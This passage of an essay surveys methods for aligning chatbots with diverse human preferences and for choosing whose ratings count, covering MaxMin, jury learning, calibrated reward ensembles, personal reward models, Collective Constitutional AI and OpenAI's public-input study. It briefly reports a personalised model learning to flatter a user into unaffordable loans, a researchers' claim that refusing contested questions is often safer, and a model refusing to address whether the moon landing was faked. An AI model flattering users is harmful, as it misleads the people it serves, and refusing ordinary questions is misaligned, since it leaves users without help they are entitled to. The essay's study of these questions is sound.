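| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

The paper's headline gain of "up to 20%" matches the mathematics result with a 5 percent minority, where the win rate against a policy trained on the true preferences rose from 4.9 to 25.3 percent. But with a minority of 15 or 20 percent, MaxMin did better. MaxMin itself did better with a 1 percent minority than with a 5 percent one, so some of these differences are probably due to unstable training. Sharing traits also has a limit, since training can learn that the minority likes step-by-step explanations only from the minority's own judgements.

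Both methods also have to compare one group's scores with another's, but a group's choices between answers don't show where its scale starts. If the program set all the minority's scores 20 points higher, the majority would always look worse off and the chatbot would always give A. If it raised the majority's scores instead, the chatbot would always give B. This is why Shirali and colleagues' result rules out MaxMin. A developer could fix the scales by counting each group's favourite answer as 1 and its least favourite as 0, but then the chatbot would give each answer half the time.

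MaxMin ignores a group's size, which is a serious problem if the group's views are harmful. Suppose 1 percent of raters are satisfied only by answers that insult immigrants. They could remain the worst-off group throughout training, and the policy would keep moving towards their preferences. To prevent this, the developer would have to exclude them, and so decide which preferences deserve protection.

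### Choosing the jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) explicitly leaves that decision to the developer. The method is designed for classifiers, such as a filter that detects toxic comments. The dataset contained 107,620 comments, each scored from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280, along with the raters' gender, ethnicity, politics and other characteristics.

1. A model learns to predict how each individual rater would score a new comment, using the text, the rater's identity and the rater's groups.
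2. The developer fills the 12 seats of a jury by characteristics, for example six women and six men.
3. The program draws 100 juries that fit this description and averages the predicted scores within each.
4. The median jury gives the verdict, and the program reports how many juries disagreed with it.

The program can also search for the smallest change of seats that would reverse the verdict. If juries drawn at random from the population decided the loan prompt, 88 percent would choose A, 8 percent would tie and 4 percent would choose B. Reserving seven seats for the minority would reverse the usual result.

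The model's predictions for individual raters were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that did not account for who was rating. A version given each rater's groups but not their identity was off by 0.81, so much of the improvement came from learning about individuals. The standard classifier was also much less accurate for some groups than for others. Its error was 1.12 for Black raters and 0.83 for Asian raters, while jury learning reduced these to 0.65 and 0.62.

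Sixteen moderators of online communities then designed juries, which had on average 2.9 times the share of non-white jurors in the original data and 31.5 times the share of non-binary jurors. Their verdicts differed from the standard classifier's on 13.6 percent of comments, usually more divisive ones. Some verdicts would probably have differed even with the original mix of people, because jury learning also predicted the average score of the dataset's own raters better than the standard classifier did. A jury with the original mix would have been a useful control.

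Group labels are a crude way to choose jurors. Gordon and colleagues reduce this problem by predicting each juror's judgments individually and showing how each juror compares with the rest of their group. They also acknowledge that a developer who picks racist jurors will get a racist classifier. This could happen by accident, because a developer can't tell from a label such as "woman over 50" whether a juror is racist. They recommend publishing the jury's make-up so that the people affected can object to it.

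### Keeping the split

*Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out that a method can take account of diversity and still reduce several acceptable answers to one target. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by training an ensemble of reward models, each with its own share of the vote. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers A and B, the share of its votes for A equals the share of people who prefer A. On the loan prompt, seven of ten equally weighted models would favour A and three would favour B.

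Training requires several people's judgements on each pair but no information about who they are.

1. The program fits one reward model to the share of people who chose each answer, instead of to the majority's choice.
2. For every pair, it subtracts the ensemble's share of votes from the people's.
3. It trains another reward model on the remaining errors and adds it to the ensemble.
4. It adjusts the voting weights of all the models, then returns to the second step.

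On four datasets, ensembles of two to four models matched people's votes better than any single model that assigns every vote to one answer, and the improvement levelled off at about six models. That baseline is rather weak, because an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model can also predict a split vote, such as 70 percent for answer A and 30 percent for answer B. The ensemble's main advantage comes in the next stage of training, when each of its reward models can be used to train a separate policy. Some of those policies will still give B, whereas a policy trained on the single Bradley-Terry reward would almost always give A.

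Halpern and colleagues suggest three ways to use these policies. The chatbot can show answers from all of them or merge them into one, use the policy that best fits the user's stated preference, or pick a policy at random according to its weight. Random choice suits stories and pictures, where variety is welcome. It would suit loan advice poorly, because two people in the same situation could get opposite advice. For highly contested or sensitive questions, the researchers think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer.

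An ensemble that matches the population will also include its harmful views. Halpern and colleagues therefore propose removing any reward model that disagrees with people much more often than the best possible one does, and prove that this need not damage calibration much. But this test measures how unpopular a view is, so a harmful view that most people share would pass. Whether a minority view passes depends on the limit. Suppose every prompt divides the same people 70 to 30. A reward model that always sides with the majority disagrees with 30 percent of people, the lowest possible rate, and one that always sides with the minority disagrees with 70 percent. A limit of twice the lowest rate (60 percent) would remove the minority's model, but a limit of three times that rate (90 percent) would keep it.

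The reward models also may not match real groups. If 30 percent of people would help the brother and 30 percent prefer religious advice, the vote shares do not show whether these are the same people. A user who picks a policy because she likes its advice about family might get religious advice she does not want.

A cheaper approach keeps one reward model but makes it less confident about contested pairs. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, call this reward regularisation. A language model, Llama 3 70B, judges each pair ten times, and the program calculates a margin:

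m = |number of judgements for A − 5| / 5

The margin m is 1 if all ten judgements agree, 0.4 for a 7 to 3 split and 0 for an even one. During training, the program subtracts m from the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers before applying the Bradley-Terry formula. The chosen answer therefore needs a larger lead when the judgements agree.

If people's choices on many similar prompts split 70 to 30, the margin raises the fitted gap between A and B from 0.85 to 1.04. If they split 90 to 10, it raises the gap from 2.20 to 2.91. The gap grows much less for the more contested pair, but A still scores higher, so training with a weak penalty would still make the chatbot give A almost every time. Regularisation can make a reward model's confidence more realistic without making the chatbot's answers more varied.

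Padmakumar and colleagues tested the method on 150 pairs of answers. Three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each answer. The correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63 on prompts with several good answers, and barely changed on prompts with one correct answer. The test was small, and it compared the model's predictions with three people's guesses about what others would want. Ten judgements from one language model are also a poor substitute for judgements from ten people. If Llama 3 wrongly advised refusing the loan all ten times, training would treat a contested question as settled. The researchers recognise that synthetic judgements may misrepresent users, but used them because collecting several human judgements for every pair would cost too much.

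### A model for each user

If each user has a personal reward model, nobody has to accept an answer chosen for somebody else. On the loan prompt, this gives an average value of 8, far more than any single policy can achieve. Few users would answer enough questions to train such a model from scratch, so most methods first learn from many people how preferences tend to differ, then estimate where a new user falls within that range.

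Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, do this for simulated vehicles and robots.

1. A neural network turns each recorded piece of behaviour, such as a drive along a motorway, into a list of numbers.
2. For every comparison in the crowd's data, the program subtracts the rejected behaviour's list from the chosen one's.
3. A standard statistical method, principal component analysis, finds the main directions in which these differences vary. One might correspond to driving faster. The program keeps each direction and its opposite.
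4. A new user compares a few pairs, and the directions that best predict the user's choices get the most weight.
5. The weighted directions form the user's reward, and reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximise it.

Suppose there are only two directions, "faster" and "slower". If "faster" gives each of the user's choices a probability of 90 percent and "slower" gives each 10 percent, their weights are 0.9 and 0.1. Further choices make these weights more reliable, but do not push them towards 1 and 0 if the pattern continues.

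Kalra and colleagues' method can learn from anonymous crowd data. An earlier method, variational preference learning, needs to know which rater made each choice, requires a fixed number of answers from every new user, and can stop distinguishing between users altogether. Kalra and colleagues report that their method predicted new users' choices more accurately than the earlier one, produced policies of competitive quality, and cost much less to train. It still needs a separate round of reinforcement learning for each user, which might suit a household robot but would be very expensive for a chatbot with millions of users.

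A model fitted to a user's approval may also learn to flatter. If the woman has already decided to lend the money, she may reward any reply that praises her generosity, and the chatbot could keep encouraging loans she can't afford. Halpern and colleagues warn that extreme personalisation can create echo chambers, which is one reason they prefer a small ensemble. Shirali and colleagues think a single policy may be better when a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. A developer could combine the two approaches by letting users choose how blunt the chatbot is but requiring every version to mention that the brother may not repay the loan.

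### People missing from the pool

All these methods depend on the preferences that the available raters revealed. Suppose no rater has a religious objection to charging interest. Averaging then gives no weight to people who do, MaxMin finds no group for them, and the ensemble matches a split of opinion that leaves them out. Post-stratification cannot correct this either.

Personal models offer more hope, because someone missing from the original data can later become a user and answer questions. But the program can represent that person's preferences only as a combination of directions it found in other people's choices. If nobody's choices depended on interest, it will probably treat the new user's objection to it as random error. Kalra and colleagues report good results for users whose preferences fell outside the original data, but their driving task had only three objectives: speed, keeping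 to the right-hand lane and avoiding collisions. New users could differ in how they weighed these objectives without caring about any others.

Jury learning makes some missing groups easier to notice. If too few raters come from a group, the developer cannot give that group a jury seat until more of its members have rated comments. For this reason, Gordon and colleagues had to drop about 4 percent of the seats that moderators requested for their juries. The check works only for recorded characteristics, so a developer who never asked raters about religion would not discover that a religious group was missing.

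## Whose judgement should count?

Better sampling and training can bring a model closer to a population's views, but whether raters should represent a population at all is a separate question. Few people would want a random sample of the public to check the dose of a heart drug, or cardiologists to decide whether a chatbot may criticise the government.

Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether it would be wrong to take his dying mother to a country where assisted dying is legal. The chatbot replies that it could be an act of love if she has decided freely, mentions why many people think it is wrong, and explains the law. A developer then asks raters whether this answer is harmful. The philosopher Steve Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that the right choice of raters depends on what their judgements are for, which developers rarely make clear.

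### Extension, evidence and authority

Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. In one, extension, they stand in for the designers, who have opinions about what the chatbot should say but no time to judge every answer. A good rater gives the verdict the designers would have given, and designers who disagree with a rating have no reason to keep it.

Raters can serve as a source of evidence by telling designers something they don't already know. This may be a fact, such as whether the chatbot has described the law correctly, or a community's opinion, such as whether most people would find the answer offensive. Designers who ignore good evidence are being irrational, even if they started out with a different opinion.

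Raters have authority when their decision gives the designers a reason to change the model even if the decision is wrong. That reason comes from who the raters are, whereas judgements used as evidence matter for their content. Coyne compares a group with this authority to a "mini-legislature". Drivers have a reason to obey a speed limit they consider too low, even if the members of parliament who set it know no more than they do about braking distances.

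The table applies the three roles to the answer about assisted dying, with evidence about facts and evidence about opinions in separate rows.

| Role | Who should rate | Question for the raters | Check on the ratings | Combining the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers do | Does this answer fit company policy? | Agreement with the designers' own ratings | One verdict, with disagreement treated as noise |
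| Evidence about facts | Lawyers and palliative care doctors | Given what you know, is anything here false or dangerous? | Agreement among the experts | Usually one verdict |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people here find this offensive? | Not agreement, since the community may be divided | The share who say yes |
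| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the chatbot be allowed to give this answer? | Not agreement, for the same reason | Whatever rule is fair, with majority vote as a starting point |

Agreement between raters is a good sign only if there is a standard for them to agree on. If 30 percent of a community would find an answer offensive, about 30 percent of a representative sample should too, and a developer who removed those raters as outliers would lose that information.

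Instructions often leave the rater's role unclear. If the question is "Is this harmful?", one rater may apply what she takes to be company policy, another may follow his conscience, and a third may guess what her neighbours would think. Coyne calls this fragmentation and suggests that it partly explains why raters agree so little. Researchers could test this by having similar groups rate the same answers, with each group asked a different question from the table. Coyne also calls for experiments on how instructions affect judgements.

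### Why a screened panel cannot speak for the public

Raters cannot both extend the designers' judgement and exercise authority over it. Suppose 55 percent of the public think the chatbot should not give the answer about assisted dying, while the designers think it should. Suppose also that the developer screens candidate raters for agreement with the designers on other sensitive questions. If 80 percent of the people who share the designers' view pass the test, but only 40 percent of the others do, 62 percent of those who pass will approve of the answer. The panel will then decide the opposite of what most of the public want, and the developer can still say that ordinary people made the decision.

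The panel would lack authority even if its verdict matched the public's. Its authority depends on representing people other than the designers, but the designers excluded everyone who failed their test. Coyne makes the same objection to coaching raters with worked examples and overruling them when they deviate.

Screening for agreement makes sense when the developer openly treats raters as substitutes, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. It becomes misleading when the developer presents those substitutes as independent judges. Coyne calls this misattribution and warns that the raters may then seem responsible for a harmful answer even though the developer kept control.

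By this standard, Coyne may be too generous to jury learning. He counts it as an example of authority because it makes the developer state whose judgements decide the outcome. But the developer also chooses the jurors, so a jury could depend on the designers as much as a screened panel does. It would have a better claim to authority if an independent party or a lottery decided its make-up.

Other combinations are easier to defend. When designers want only to follow community standards, raters who provide evidence about those standards also extend the designers' own judgement. Raters can also provide evidence and have authority at the same time. Coyne cites the philosopher David Estlund's comparison with juries, whose verdicts people have reason to accept both because juries tend to find the truth and because jurors are chosen at random.

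### Should developers decide?

The simplest position is that developers should decide how their models behave and take responsibility for the results. They own the product, and its answers affect their reputation. Coyne finds this fairly persuasive for matters of style, such as whether a chatbot sounds excited or neutral. Leaving the decision to developers also makes clear who is to blame when something goes wrong.

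But it gives a few people a great deal of power, and Coyne warns of elitism and paternalism. Accountability also requires somebody who can hold the developer responsible. A customer who finds a chatbot too chatty can switch to another, but the dying mother may never have used the chatbot that advised her son, and may never find out what it told him. The argument from ownership is therefore much weaker for answers that affect people other than the user.

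### Experts and people at risk

Experts' judgement should count most on questions of fact. Asking more people helps only if each of them is more likely than not to be right, a result known as Condorcet's jury theorem. If 11 raters judge independently and each is right 70 percent of the time, their majority is right 92 percent of the time. If a common misconception lowers each rater's accuracy to 40 percent, the majority is right just 25 percent of the time, and a larger sample would do even worse.

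A doctor can judge whether the chatbot has described a drug correctly, but cannot tell from medical training alone whether it is wrong to help a parent die. Experts may also bring their own values to questions that seem technical, as the three psychiatrists did when they rated mental health advice.

Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?*, argue that even a well-qualified group will miss things if its members are too alike. They base this on three ideas from the philosophy of science:

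- **Knowledge is spread among people.** A company that reviews its weaknesses will get a more reliable picture by asking staff at every level than by asking only its top managers.
- **Contrast exposes blind spots.** During the Covid pandemic, social scientists and managers of retirement homes drew attention to problems that medical experts had neglected.
- **Social position affects what people notice.** Studies of primates concentrated on the role of males in social hierarchies until more women entered the field and noticed how active the females were.

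In the assisted dying example, a disabled rater might notice that an answer treats dependence on others as a reason to die, which a panel of healthy lawyers and doctors might overlook. This supports using a diverse pool rather than a representative one. If 2 percent of people would spot the problem, a random sample of 50 raters would include none of them 36 percent of the time, so the developer would do better to recruit a few such people on purpose. Coyne reaches the same conclusion about evidence of harm.

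Barman, Lohse and de Regt follow the philosopher Heather Douglas in arguing that judgements of fact already involve moral values, against the objection that such values have no place there. Before calling an answer safe, a rater has to decide how much evidence is enough, and this depends on how bad a mistake would be. Douglas argues that a judgement can still be objective in other ways, for example if it comes from open discussion among people with different outlooks.

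A more practical worry is that a broader pool of raters may know less about the subject. Barman, Lohse and de Regt mention that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 percent between March and June 2023, and ask whether feedback from a more varied group of users could harm performance. The drop alone is not evidence of this, since some other change to the model could have caused it. They suggest giving more weight to raters with relevant expertise, which seems sensible for questions of fact but does not help with moral disputes, where people also disagree about who the experts are.

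The pluralist argument is weaker for deciding what to do about harm than for noticing it. Someone at risk may be the first to see that an answer is dangerous, but this does not establish how much the danger should count against the answer's value to other people. People on both sides of a question may also be at risk. On assisted dying, some disabled people fear pressure to end their lives, and some terminally ill people fear being forced to endure a painful death. Giving extra weight to people at risk does not resolve this conflict unless somebody first decides which risk matters more.

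Pluralists also have to decide which views to leave out. Barman, Lohse and de Regt do not want racist or sexist values to guide the instructions for raters, and propose the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a boundary because many countries already accept it, at least in law. A diverse panel would write the instructions within that boundary and decide whether an unusual rater had made a mistake or held a value nobody had considered. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the panel raises the same problems as choosing the raters. The Declaration also leaves many disputes open. It protects both life and liberty, so both sides of the assisted dying debate can appeal to it.

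### A sample that nobody elected

When reasonable people persistently disagree on a question and no independent standard settles it, Coyne thinks either the designers or a sample with authority could decide. He favours the sample when the decision greatly affects the public.

Coyne accepts the objection that nobody voted for these people, and also accepts that the public never consented to their authority. His reply starts from philosophers who argue that a lottery is a better way to choose political representatives than an election. Most people would reject letting one randomly chosen stranger decide for them, but Coyne thinks a representative group is easier to accept. The developer must also agree to be bound by the group's decisions, much as a government can set up an independent agency and then leave it alone.

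The comparison with an agency only partly works. An elected government passes on some of the authority voters gave it, whereas a company can pass on only its control over its own product. A sample could therefore bind the company without a public mandate. But Coyne claims only that the sample's decisions give the developer somewhat binding reasons, not that they have the force of law. The realistic alternative is often a decision by employees, whom the public did not elect either.

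The reply holds only if people are chosen by a real lottery, so it would not apply to an opt-in panel, even one that fills every quota. A sample of Americans would also have no obvious claim to decide what a chatbot tells people in Kenya.

Coyne treats majority rule as the default way to settle disagreements, partly because people who lose one vote may win the next. This reason applies only weakly to a religious minority that would lose on assisted dying, abortion and most other moral questions. A fair procedure might therefore need to give such groups extra influence or protect some of their interests from the vote, and voting theory cannot determine which.

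### Splitting the question

Coyne recommends dividing a judgement such as "harmful" into parts and choosing separate raters for each. For the answer about assisted dying, lawyers and doctors could check the facts, a representative sample could report whether the answer would offend people, and the designers could choose the tone. A random sample of people with the authority to decide could then determine whether the chatbot should say that helping the mother might be an act of love, or only set out the arguments on each side.

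Somebody still has to combine the results. If the facts are correct and only 20 percent of people are offended, but a narrow majority of the sample would prefer no opinion, the developer has to know whose judgement takes priority. Coyne answers that the same three roles apply here, so the designers, experts or a public sample could decide. This is a reasonable way to organise the decision, but someone must still choose which of the three gets to make it.

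People may also disagree about which kind of question they are facing, and whoever sorts the questions has a large influence on who gets to answer them. Coyne would let a public sample decide whether a chatbot should state who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer, even though he thinks there is a fact about who won. Someone else might say that a chatbot should always state established facts, whatever the public votes for. A person who believes that moral questions have correct answers might want philosophers or clergy to judge the answer about assisted dying.

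### Collective Constitutional AI

Members of the public can help write the principles that a model applies when it judges answers, instead of rating the answers themselves. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tried this in 2023, and *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes the results. A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population on age, gender, income and region, but its tools did not let the researchers include race. The researchers also excluded the people least familiar with generative AI, those who had neither read about it nor discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

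The process had four main steps:

1. Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave. The researchers supplied the first 21, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing principles. After 30 votes, participants could add their own.
2. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and statements that they considered nonsensical, offensive, unclear or irrelevant, which left 275.
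3. A program sorted participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted, and gave each statement a score for how well both groups supported it.
4. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own principles. They merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful".

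The score in the third step is called group-aware consensus:

consensus = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

Suppose group A contains 80 percent of the participants and group B the rest. If 95 percent of group A and 60 percent of group B agree with a statement, it has 88 percent support overall but a consensus score of only 0.57. A statement that 85 percent of group A and 86 percent of group B agree with has about 85 percent support overall but scores 0.73. The cutoff was 0.723, so only the second statement would have been included.

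This protects a small group from a large one, but it also means that a statement could pass only if at least 72 percent of each group agreed with it. The process was good at finding common ground but could not settle the disputes that seem to most need a public decision. For example, a principle about assisted dying that divided the public 55 to 45 would have been left out. Huang and colleagues also left trade-offs between conflicting principles to the model and did not ask participants how to handle them.

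About half the ideas in the public's principles also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities, and tended to describe what a chatbot should do instead of what it should avoid. The researchers trained one model on each set of principles and kept everything else the same. The two models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. The public's model explained the evidence that the moon landing was real when asked whether it was faked, while the other model refused to answer.

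Surprisingly, the public's model was 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to the opinions of every American political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion on political questions. People may want a chatbot to be impartial rather than to share their views, in which case the model would score lower on a comparison with opinion polls for doing what they want.

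Human raters saw little difference between the models. The models' helpfulness scores were almost equal, and their harm scores differed by 22 Elo points, which corresponds to one model winning about 53 percent of comparisons. It is unclear which model did better on harm because the paper's text and table label the scale in opposite directions.

Participants' votes determined much of the content, but the researchers had the final say over which statements were irrelevant, where to put the cutoff and how to word the instructions. For example, they removed a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because changing the principles could not give the model that ability. They tried to limit their influence by having several people merge statements independently. They also acknowledge that they could not directly measure whether the model followed its principles.

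### Public input on OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and everyone had to be able to read English. For each of five to 20 prompts on contested subjects, participants ranked four possible answers and explained their choices. They did not read the Model Spec.

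The researchers then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time. This is weaker support for the Model Spec than it seems, because OpenAI had already trained the model on human preferences. The model may have ranked some answers highly because people like such answers, not because the rules favour them. The disagreements were also concentrated in a few areas, including political content, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories, and high agreement on other topics, such as honesty, does not address objections to the rules in those areas.

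Researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI then reviewed internally. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience. Despite substantial support from participants, it rejected a proposal to allow more tailored political content because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. It postponed a proposal to allow erotica for consenting adults.

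Caution was reasonable because participants judged single answers and had no opportunity to consider what would happen if millions of people received personalised propaganda. But because OpenAI can reject any proposal, it is treating the public's views as evidence rather than as binding. OpenAI also states that changes to its highest-level rules are less likely to be adopted, and that it did not check its final proposals with participants. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents collective alignment as a way to "help keep humanity in control", which could lead readers to think the public has more power than it does.

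The follow-up study *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) uses participants' views to examine models without turning those views into rules. It draws on criteria that the original participants rated or wrote for each prompt, such as presenting both sides of an argument about universal basic income. After cleaning, the dataset contained about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. One version keeps conflicting criteria. A shorter version usually keeps the four highest-rated criteria that are compatible with one another, and Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that it often reflects the dominant views among participants.

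To test the criteria, the researchers asked 982 people, 297 of them new to the project, to rank more answers. The higher-scoring answer matched an individual's preference a little over 60 percent of the time and the group's average ranking about 75 percent of the time, so the criteria describe the group better than they describe its individual members.

The longer version multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, so even this version is not a vote. When a participant added a criterion, only that participant rated it. A criterion that one person added and rated 10 counts as much as one that 16 people rated 5 on average. This weighting lets unusual concerns show up, which is useful for finding problems, but it would be hard to defend as a way for the public to make decisions.

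Hitzig and colleagues stress that the criteria represent the participants, not OpenAI, and that a higher score is not always better, because a criterion may conflict with principles such as safety. OpenAI has continued to revise the Model Spec, and its update of 18 August 2026 covered relationships between chatbots and teenagers, false premises in users' questions, and clarity about what a model can do. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list these changes without attributing any of them to public input.
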